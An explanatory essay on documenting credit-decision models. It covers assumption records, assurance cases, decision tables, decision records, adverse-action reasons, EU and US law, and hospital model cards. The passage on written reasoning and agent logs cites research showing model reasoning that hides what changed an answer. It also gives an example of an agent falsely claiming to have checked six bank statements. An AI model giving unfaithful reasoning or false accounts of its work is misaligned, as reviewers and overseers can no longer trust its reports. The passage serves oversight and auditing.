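In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC wants risk ratings to reflect the consequences of a failure, not technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may be rated riskier than an advanced one that drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank "may" document what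 a system is and isn't designed to do, and that the framework creates no new requirements.

The PRA's principles apply to models regardless of technology, and they cover qualitative outputs, such as a yes or no about irregular income, as well as numbers. But they apply only to firms with permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models, which excludes many smaller lenders. Firms within scope must assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and make a named senior manager responsible. Their central list of models must include each model's assumptions and operating boundaries, meaning the range of data from which the bank estimated the model. If nobody in the training data borrowed more than £25,000, an application for £40,000 is outside the boundaries, and the PRA tells banks to assume a higher risk of error there.

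### Assurance cases

A list of assumptions doesn't show how much depends on each one. An assurance case does. It is a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence, and it marks the assumptions along the way. Engineers have long used assurance cases for the safety of railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. In one common notation, rectangles contain claims, circles contain evidence, and ovals marked "A" contain assumptions. For the loan model, part of the case might look like this:

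- Main claim: the model is accurate enough to decide applications for unsecured personal loans.
  - The rules are wrong about no more than 8% of the applicants they decide. Evidence: results on 6,000 past loans, and a validator's report on reading the rules.
  - The boosted trees are wrong about no more than 14.5% of the deferred applicants. Evidence: results on 4,000 past loans.
  - Assumption behind both claims: new applicants resemble the borrowers in the test.

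From the layout, a reviewer can see that two kinds of evidence support the rules and only one supports the black box. The reviewer can also see that a single false assumption would undermine both claims, even though every test result would still be correct.

The people who write an assurance case usually want its conclusion to be true, which can make the case unreliable. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, found that those responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Bankers could easily take the same view of a credit model that has made money for a decade.

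### A record for the loan model

The loan bank's record might begin with one assumption of each kind. The evidence and thresholds below are invented but specific enough for a validator to check.

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Test | Review if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: refused applicants would repay as often as approved ones with the same characteristics. | None. All 60,000 training loans went to approved applicants. | Head of credit data | Lend to 400 randomly chosen applicants whom the old policy would refuse and the model rates at 5% risk. | 30 or more default. |
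| Target: a loan marked "repaid" after two years doesn't lose money later. | 3% of the loans from 2019 marked "repaid" later lost money. | Finance manager | Follow each year's loans to the end, separately for long and short credit histories. | The figure exceeds 5% in either group. |
| Method: the boosted trees' risk estimates are accurate just below the 9% pass mark. | 41 of 500 test loans with estimates between 7% and 9% defaulted. | Lead developer | Count defaults among the next 500 such loans. | 55 or more default. |
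| Use: the bank will manage new loans as it managed the old ones. | Branch procedures for 2019 to 2022, including monthly calls to borrowers with an earlier default. | Head of collections | Compare every planned change with the old procedures. | A change affects any group that the model treats differently. |
| Stability: borrowers behave as they did from 2019 to 2022. | 4% of past borrowers missed a payment in their first six months. | Head of personal lending | Calculate the same figure for every 2,500 new loans. | It exceeds 5%. |

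The bank should set the thresholds before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. In the first row, the model predicts 20 defaults among the 400 borrowers. If that prediction is right, there is only about a 2% chance of 30 or more defaults. If the true default rate is 20%, as in the earlier example of people in new jobs, the bank will see about 80 defaults and the problem will be obvious. If the true rate is 7.5%, the test won't detect the error about half the time, so a bank that wants to detect an error of that size reliably needs a larger sample.

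The test also costs money. At £4,000 per bad loan, 80 defaults would cost £320,000, compared with £800,000 if the bank relied on the model and approved all 1,000 such applicants.

The last row uses missed payments in the first six months because the bank would otherwise wait two years to find out that borrowers had changed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended early warnings of this kind for models that predict far ahead, but said they should not replace the full comparison. If missed payments rose above 5%, the head of personal lending would have to find out why, although the rise wouldn't prove that the model had failed.

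The bank can still use the model if an entry in the evidence column is "None". In 2011, the agencies allowed banks to use a model they couldn't yet fully validate if they documented the gap, told the people relying on the model about it and added other controls. Until the two-year results of the first test are in, the bank could cap each loan at £2,000 for the kinds of applicant it used to refuse.

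## Recording decision logic and individual decisions

The bank's decision logic is the whole route from an application to an action. It includes the rules and the boosted trees. It also includes the 9% pass mark, an officer's power to override a refusal, and any £2,000 cap the bank puts on some loans while it waits for evidence, none of which is part of the model. Someone who had only the model file therefore couldn't work out what the bank would do with a given applicant.

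The record of the decision logic applies to all applicants and changes only when the bank issues a new version. A decision record covers one applicant and contains what someone would need to reconstruct her case later. It depends on the record of the logic, since nobody can interpret "declined under row 2 of version 3.2" if the bank has deleted version 3.2. The ICO's *Documentation* suggests that organisations record how they will track each model update, so that they can explain how one version reached a decision and why another might have reached a different one. The ICO expects less detail for a system that recommends films than for one used in recruitment.

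### Decision tables

A decision table sets out logic with one rule per row and one condition per column. Banks and software companies often draw these tables in a standard form, *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN, 2026), published by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium.

Suppose the loan bank has only three rules, applied in order. It approves anyone who earns over £60,000. It then declines anyone with more than two missed payments in the past two years. Finally, it approves anyone with no missed payments and debts below 20% of income, and it defers everyone else. As a decision table, the list could look like this:

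| Row | Income | Missed payments | Debts as a share of income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over £60,000 | – | – | Approve |
| 2 | £60,000 or less | 3 or more | – | Decline |
| 3 | £60,000 or less | None | Below 20% | Approve |
| 4 | £60,000 or less | None | 20% or more | Defer |
| 5 | £60,000 or less | 1 or 2 | – | Defer |

A dash means the condition doesn't matter for that row. Every applicant matches exactly one row, so the order of the rows makes no difference. This is a "unique" table, the default type in DMN.

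The bank could have copied its list into a "first" table, in which the first matching row applies. That would take only four rows, but the second would read "3 or more missed payments: decline", which isn't true of someone who earns £70,000. OMG advises against "first" tables because their meaning depends on the order of the rows, which makes them hard to check by hand. The unique table avoids this because each row includes the earlier conditions, so any row that approves or declines is a sufficient reason by itself.

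The drawback is that a list of 28 rules could turn into a very long table. If the first rule had two conditions, an applicant could fail it in two ways, and the later rows might have to be split to cover both. The bank could have staff maintain the short list and software generate the full row for each decision record.

Software can also check a unique table for gaps and overlaps. If one row covered incomes over £60,000 and the others covered incomes under £60,000, an applicant who earned exactly £60,000 would match no row. Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to see in ordinary program code.

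### Where the black-box score enters

A DMN model normally contains several decisions, and a diagram shows which of them supply inputs to others. For the loan model, one decision applies the table above, another estimates the risk of default, and a third combines the two results:

| Row | Result of the rules | Estimated risk of default | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | – | Approve |
| 2 | Decline | – | Decline |
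| 3 | Defer | Below 9% | Approve |
| 4 | Defer | 9% or more | Decline |

Only the third column uses the boosted trees. DMN treats them as a function that takes inputs and returns a value, and it doesn't limit how complicated the function can be. OMG's *Allow ONNX as well as PMML functions* (2023) proposed that the function could be a model stored in ONNX, a common file format for trained models. DMN has allowed this since version 1.6, which became the formal standard in September 2026.

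The dashes in the first two rows show a validator that the black box can't change a decision the rules have made, whatever score it gives. But the table could mislead someone who reads it quickly. Its four plain rows make it look fully interpretable, although one column contains the output of hundreds of trees.

A person can occupy the same place in the diagram. In OMG's example loan process, included with the standard, a table assigns each application one of three outcomes: "decline", "accept without review" or "refer for adjudication". A credit officer decides the referred cases. For that decision, the example records the question, the permitted answers and the information the officer receives, but no logic. The imaginary bank aims to decide at least 90% of applications without an officer, so the documented rules would cover most cases but not the ones that needed the most judgement.

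Overrides are harder to accommodate, because a row with any exception is no longer a sufficient reason for a decision. The bank should therefore record who may override a decision and on what grounds. It should also count how often officers override each row, since a row they overrule constantly is probably a bad rule.

DMN also lets the bank link each table to its authority, such as a lending policy or a named manager, and attach a note to each row. The standard does not define how software retrieves these notes when making a decision. A bank that uses them to record why a rule exists has to check that its system copies them into the decision records.

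### Two decision records

The following records are for two invented applicants, both of whom the bank declined.

| Field | Applicant decided by a rule | Deferred applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 3 March 2026, for £5,000 | 4 March 2026, for £5,000 |
| Inputs | Income £31,000, from payslips. Four missed payments, from a credit bureau file of 3 March. Debts 12% of income. | Income £24,000, from payslips. One missed payment, from a credit bureau file of 4 March. Debts £9,000, or 37.5% of income. Another 37 characteristics, stored in full. |
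| Versions | Decision tables 3.2 | Decision tables 3.2; boosted trees 3.0, with a checksum of the file |
| Result of the rules | Row 2: decline | Row 5: defer |
| Estimated risk | Not calculated | 11.2% |
| Action | Decline | Decline, because the risk is 9% or more |
| Human action | None | An officer reviewed the file and did not override |
| Reason sent | "You earn £60,000 or less and missed more than two payments in the past two years." | "Debts relative to income. Time in current job." |
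| Source of the reason | The row itself | SHAP values, compared with applicants just below 9% |

A reviewer can check the first decision by hand. She finds row 2 in version 3.2 and compares the four missed payments with the bureau file. If two of them belonged to somebody else, correcting the mistake would move the applicant to row 5, which sends him to the black box rather than granting him a loan. The reviewer can also search for every other applicant who matched row 2 while that version was in use. The bank should have declined all of them except where it recorded an override.

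For the second decision, she can confirm that the rules deferred the applicant, run version 3.0 of the trees on the stored inputs, and check whether the answer is again 11.2%. If she gets 10.4%, either the inputs or the model file can't be the ones the bank used. She can also change one input at a time. If reducing the debts to £7,000 lowers the estimate to 8.8%, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved her with debts of £7,000 and everything else unchanged.

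She can't find out why these 40 characteristics together produce 11.2% and not 8%. The two reasons in the letter came from a separate calculation, and other people with the same debts and the same time in their job may have got loans. The bank could store the path the applicant took through every tree, which could mean 1,500 answers in a model the size of the fraud-blocking system described earlier. Even with this complete record, the reviewer still wouldn't understand the decision.

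For such a replay, the bank needs its own copy of the inputs, because a credit file changes every month. Blank inputs also need care, because a model may treat them alike even when they have different causes. In OMG's example, the process skips the credit bureau for some applicants, which leaves their credit score empty, but someone with no credit history might also have an empty score. The bank should also keep the unrounded score, since a risk of 8.96% would be an approval but looks like a refusal when rounded to 9.0%.

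### Reason codes in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must send an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score.

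The reasons usually come from a list of short standard phrases called reason codes. With a scorecard, a computer can select them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two methods, both of which identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The table applies both methods to an invented applicant who scored 95 points and needed 160.

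| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 20 | 45 | 25 | 52 | 32 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 50 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 28 | 18 | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 35 | 40 | 5 | 48 | 13 |

Under the first method her main reason is debt, and under the second it is missed payments. Both answers are lawful, and both come from a scorecard that anyone at the bank can read. The choice of comparison group therefore affects the reasons even when the model is not a black box.

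Boosted trees don't assign points to each factor, so a lender has to create a substitute, typically with SHAP values. The commentary describes two methods and allows others that produce substantially similar results. But its drafters had scorecards in mind, and it isn't obvious what "similar" means for a model with no points to compare.

The law requires less than a sufficient explanation. According to the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough as a reason. The commentary also states that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A notice may therefore meet the requirements even if another applicant with the same four problems got a loan.

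For a deferring model, the commentary's treatment of mixed systems matters more. If a lender refuses someone because of a single automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that factor. If a score falls in a grey band and an officer then assesses and refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and her assessment. An American lender with the loan bank's model would need to know whether the rules or the black box produced each refusal. It would also need reasons from the black box for the deferred applicants, who made up 1,500 of the 2,000 refusals in the earlier example. The lender would therefore still need post-hoc explanations, though for fewer applicants than if the black box decided every case.

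The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender couldn't use a complex algorithm if this prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender couldn't tick the nearest reason on the government's sample form if it wasn't the real one. For example, a lender that refused someone credit because of where she shopped would have to say so.

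The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. This didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. The bureau didn't have to find the circulars wrong to withdraw them. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, by the law firm Krieg DeVault, summarises the bureau's reasoning that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and reissued only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. Lenders can no longer rely on the circulars for the bureau's reading of the law. But Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models, so it would be unwise to conclude that "the model is too complicated" has become an acceptable answer.

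### Testing the tools that produce reasons

Whether a lender using a black-box model can comply depends on how well explanation tools identify the factors behind its decisions. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated tools from seven technology companies and several free ones. Every company explained the same four credit models: a logistic regression, a small neural network using only a few characteristics, a boosted-tree model, and a large neural network using hundreds. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. The data came from a credit bureau and covered a representative sample of American consumers from 2009 to 2017.

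The researchers judged each tool by three criteria. Fidelity is the ability to identify characteristics that are related to the model's prediction. Consistency is the degree to which different tools pick the same characteristics. Usability is whether the tool's output helps someone do something, such as improve their chances of approval. The researchers applied these criteria to the legal tasks of writing adverse-action notices, looking for discrimination, and managing the risk that a model fails when conditions change.

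For each of the three tasks, some tools found relevant information about the models, but no tool did best on all three. Blattner and colleagues conclude that much depends on how lenders and vendors set up and monitor a tool. These results are more encouraging for black-box lending than the experiments on disagreement between explanation methods, because they suggest that a carefully chosen tool can be useful for a particular job. They also mean that a vendor's success with fair-lending tests is not evidence that its reason codes are accurate.

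The tests have limits that matter especially for notices. The bureau masked the descriptions of some characteristics, so the companies couldn't use everything they knew about lending. A real notice has to name the factor in words the applicant understands. The researchers' definition of fidelity also doesn't require a reason to be sufficient.

The bank could run a small version of this test on 500 deferred applicants whom it refused. It would improve the two characteristics named in each applicant's letter to the level of a typical approved applicant, then run the model again. If most would still be refused, applicants who follow the letters are fixing the wrong things.

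### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own case.

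In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. Its information also suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already been told enough.

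The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result in their own case. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the system is. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. Sending the deferred applicant a complete list of her 1,500 answers from the boosted trees would therefore not meet the requirement.

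The court suggested that, for credit profiles, it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The statement about debts of £7,000 is such an explanation, but it applies only to that applicant and doesn't tell her how her other characteristics affected the result. The bank can give the applicant who was declined under a rule a better explanation, at no extra cost, by sending him the row.

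The court also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the assessment that led to the refusal and the one it described to the customer. A company can easily create such a difference by accident, for instance by using a newer model to explain an earlier decision. The bank can avoid this by writing the explanation from the decision record.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer needed the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts receive the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over 12 months, so that she could check the company's account. That list would have included other people's data.

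The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list, but it did not let the company withhold everything either. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A bank that buys a black-box model should make sure its contract lets it show an authority how the model works, since it may otherwise owe an explanation that only the supplier can give.

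The GDPR right applies only if a decision is solely automated, so whether it covers the second record depends on what the officer's review contributed. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The review may therefore make little legal difference if the officer almost never departs from the black box's output.

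Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR will continue to govern fully automated refusals. The decision records above show whether a rule or the black box produced the recommendation and what the officer did with it, which the bank would need to know to answer a request.

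Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and help organisations monitor the systems they use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for credit. A system that logged only the time, the version and the score might well satisfy Article 12, but a reviewer couldn't reconstruct anyone's case from those logs. The Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months, but the loan bank needs two years to find out whether a borrower repaid. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep the information they used in a consumer application for 25 months.

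### Written reasoning and agent logs

If a bank uses a language model to read statements or recommend decisions, the reasoning the model writes out may not be a reliable decision record. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that when a planted hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which models answered "yes" both when asked whether one thing was larger than another and when asked the reverse, with plausible reasoning each time.

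The bank should still keep the text, because the officer may have relied on it in making the decision. It should label the text as output, not as an explanation.

Logs of what a system did are more dependable. An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by opening files or sending requests to a credit bureau. That software can record the time of each action, the exact request and the reply, without relying on the model's account of itself. If an agent claims in its summary that it checked six monthly bank statements, but the log shows that it opened only five, a reviewer can tell that the claim is false and which month to look at. The reviewer can also use the log to establish which version of the model ran, whether the agent used data it had no permission to use, and whether an officer approved the refusal before or after the letter went out.

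Even if the log shows that the agent opened all six statements, the sixth may not have influenced the recommendation. The reviewer can test this by removing the sixth statement and rerunning the agent several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same request. She also has to be sure that nobody has altered the log, so the bank should store it where neither the agent nor the lending team can change it.

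## Technical documentation required by law

Banks can largely decide what a decision record looks like, but they will have less freedom over the file that describes the whole system. Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and to keep it up to date. Authorities use this file to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must keep it for ten years.

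A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then sells or uses it under its own name. The loan bank built its own model, so it would have to write the file. If it had bought the model, the vendor would write the file and the bank would receive only instructions for use, unless its contract entitled it to more. No outside body has to approve a credit system in advance, because the provider assesses its own compliance. An authority may therefore not read the file until something has gone wrong. It can then also demand the training data and, if documents and tests have not been enough, the source code.

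Some lenders won't need a file, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Three lending rules that a manager wrote from experience would fall outside the Act, but the same rules would probably fall under it if a training algorithm had found them. The loan bank's hybrid needs a file in any case because of its boosted trees.

### What goes into the file

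Annex IV of the Act lists nine items, the second of which has eight parts. The last column of the table marks the items that concern assumptions, data or decision logic. The Act doesn't classify them this way.

| Item | Contents | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, provider, version, hardware, links to other software, user interface and instructions for use | – |
| 2(a) | How the provider developed the system, including any models or tools from other companies | Decision logic |
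| 2(b) | The general logic of the system, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises, and any trade-offs | Assumptions, decision logic |
| 2(c) | How the software components feed into each other, and the computing power used | Decision logic |
| 2(d) | Datasheets on the training data, covering origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning | Data |
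| 2(e) | The human oversight that the system needs, including technical help with interpreting its output | Decision logic |
| 2(f) | Changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance | Decision logic |
| 2(g) | Test procedures and test data, measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, and signed and dated test reports | Data |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity | – |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and requirements for input data | Assumptions, data |
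| 4 | Why the chosen performance measures suit the system | Assumptions |
| 5 | The risk management system | Assumptions |
| 6 | Changes made during the system's life | Decision logic |
| 7 | The official standards that the provider applied, or a detailed account of what it did instead | – |
| 8 | A copy of the declaration that the system complies with the Act | – |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring the system in use | Assumptions |

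Only item 2(b) mentions assumptions, and only those behind the design choices. The loan bank's assumption about refused applicants would clearly belong there. Its assumption that branches will keep making monthly calls to some borrowers is about how the bank uses the model, so it fits better under risk management in item 5. The Annex doesn't require evidence, an owner or a test for each assumption, so a bare list might be enough.

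The requirement to describe the "general logic" is also easy to meet. The bank could write that rules decide the clear cases, boosted trees estimate the risk for everyone else, and it declines anyone whose risk is 9% or more. This description would be accurate, but nobody could reconstruct a decision from it. The Annex has no item for coverage either, although 2(c) would be a sensible place to state it. A bank that wants a useful file should attach the decision tables, which add only a page or two.

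The Act's requirements for data are more detailed. Item 2(d) uses the term "datasheets", which Gebru and colleagues had proposed six years earlier, and item 3 requires accuracy figures for particular groups, similar to those in a model card. A bank that already keeps datasheets and model cards therefore has much of the required documentation. The Act lets it store this file with the documents it keeps under EU banking law.

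### Does the Act require an interpretable model?

Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This could require a model whose workings people can follow, or only enough information for them to understand its output.

The stricter reading is based on the requirement that providers design the system so that its operation is transparent. Under this reading, a SHAP chart added afterwards would not be enough. According to the preamble, the design should let deployers understand how the system works, which supports the stricter reading. If it is correct, a bank that chose boosted trees over an equally accurate scorecard would have trouble showing that it had complied.

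The looser reading rests on the requirement's purpose of helping people interpret the output. The Act requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. The instructions for use have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which would be an odd qualification if every high-risk system had to be explainable. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to the interpretation tools available, which people would hardly need if they could simply read the model. The high-risk rules also cover face recognition and AI in medical devices, which often depend on neural networks. If Article 13 required readable models, it would implicitly ban many of these systems.

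I find the looser reading more convincing, mostly because of this last point, but it still places obligations on the bank. A loan officer who sees a risk of 11.2% needs to know that it comes from the boosted trees and not from a rule. She also needs to know that the model is wrong about 17.7% of deferred applicants with short credit histories, which should make her more willing to look again. If the instructions present two SHAP reasons as the full explanation of the score, they may make her worse at interpreting it.

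The hybrid decides 60% of applications by rule, which would satisfy either reading. It defers the other 40%, which would satisfy only the looser one. Courts haven't had to choose between the two readings because Article 13 doesn't apply yet.

### A later start and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its entry into force as 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

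The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

A system already in use when the rules start to apply needs a file only if its provider later makes a significant change to its design. The loan bank could therefore keep using its 2025 model without a file. Retraining the model each year by the same method might not count as a significant change, whereas extending it to car loans probably would. A bank that expects to make such a change would be wise to start the file early, while the people who built the model still work there.

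The European Union attributes the delay to two things: the standards meant to help providers comply were late, and so were the national bodies that have to supervise providers. A harmonised standard is a technical document that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.

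By October 2026, the standards organisations had published only the standard on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, such as who is responsible for what and how staff control documents, but not how transparent a credit model has to be. A provider writing its file now has to explain at length under item 7 how it met most of the requirements, and may have to rewrite those pages when the other standards appear. The delay therefore seems reasonable, although applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection the file is meant to give them.

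The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff, give the Annex IV information in a simplified form on a template from the Commission. The Future of Life Institute notes that the amendment simplifies documentation for these firms and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff. Both categories also have financial limits. The European Union argues that growing firms struggle with paperwork much as small ones do, and shouldn't face the rules for large companies as soon as they outgrow the smaller category.

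This relief depends on the firm's size, not on how many people its system affects. An online lender with 200 staff and a turnover of €40 million counts as a medium-sized enterprise even if its model decides half a million applications a year. A simplified form with a shorter description of the hardware would do little harm, but a shorter account of the design choices and training data would leave an authority knowing least about the lenders that may have the fewest people checking their models.

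### Documentation for general-purpose models

If the loan bank uses another company's language model to read bank statements, item 2(a) requires it to describe how it used the model, and it needs information from the developer to do so. The AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep such information since August 2025, with a later deadline for older models. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form on which a developer can record this information in one place. The form covers the model's general properties, its distribution and licence, its uses, its training process and data, and the computing power and energy it needed.

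Different readers may see different parts of the form. It follows the division in Annexes XI and XII of the Act, which the table shows.

| Information | Authorities, on request | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size, types of input and output, licence and acceptable uses | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated them | Yes | Yes |
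| How the developer obtained and selected the data, and how it looked for biases | Yes | No |
| Design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |

The EU's AI Office can request the documentation, and national regulators can do so through the Office. They must give a legal basis and ask only for what they need. Developers who sign the Code also promise to answer further questions from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days. The public has no right to see the form but does get a separate summary of the training data. The Code also encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form.

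The bank would therefore not learn what the developer assumed when it designed the model, even though the bank has to document its own system's assumptions. It could ask, but the developer might reply that this information is for regulators. The bank would then have to rely on its own tests of how accurately the model reads statements.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has the legal duty and must show compliance another way. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. A bank can inspect the weights of an exempt model, but may find less documentation of how the developer produced them.

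### Model cards in American hospital software

The United States has legally required something like a model card for the software in which hospitals keep patient records, but is about to drop this requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a programme that certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

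In December 2023, ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule, which covered predictive tools such as a program that warns of sepsis. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out that the rule defined these tools regardless of their level of risk. The rule covered any tool that supported decisions and had learned from training data, so a ten-line scorecard needed the same documentation as a neural network.

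Certified software had to give its users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each such tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists, among others, the developer, the source of funding, the output, the intended use, unsuitable uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool used particular patient demographics. The descriptions had to be in plain language, on the screen or behind a link, by 31 December 2024. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their tools. "Intelligibility" was one of the eight characteristics they had to consider, but the rule didn't require a readable model.

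Such a label could have been useful for the program that used a patient's costs as a measure of medical need. If the "output" entry had accurately listed next year's predicted costs, someone at the hospital might have asked whether costs were what the hospital needed to predict.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the requirement in its HTI-5 rule. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, revised seven others and removed the "model card" requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited both a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

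ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It dropped much of the proposal and removed only 14 criteria, but it still removed the model card requirement. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. GAO's review of the rule for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the requirement will have lasted almost exactly two years.

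Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports ONC's reasons. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The final rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that developers will have more time for what their customers need, and that lower barriers to entry will give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), the trade association for developers of health records, welcomed several of the rule's changes in general terms without mentioning model cards.

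It is hard to tell how much of the savings relates to the cards. HHS values the whole rule at $1.55 billion. Pennic explains this figure as $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%, which works out to about $1.54 billion. The figure covers all the criteria that ONC removed or revised, many of which have nothing to do with AI. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that developers would save 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of 4,000 each, but that estimate was for the larger package of cuts in the proposal.

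Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some argued that ONC had the wrong reader in mind. A nurse on a night shift has no time to study a tool's training data, but the committee that decides whether to buy the tool does, as does the safety team that later compares its performance with the vendor's promises. Those readers can now get the information only by requiring it in the contract. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

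I think the objectors have the better argument. If clinicians don't open the cards, that is a good reason to stop requiring developers to build screens for them, but not to stop requiring the information. ONC could have let developers give each hospital a document instead, which would have removed some of the cost and kept most of the benefit.

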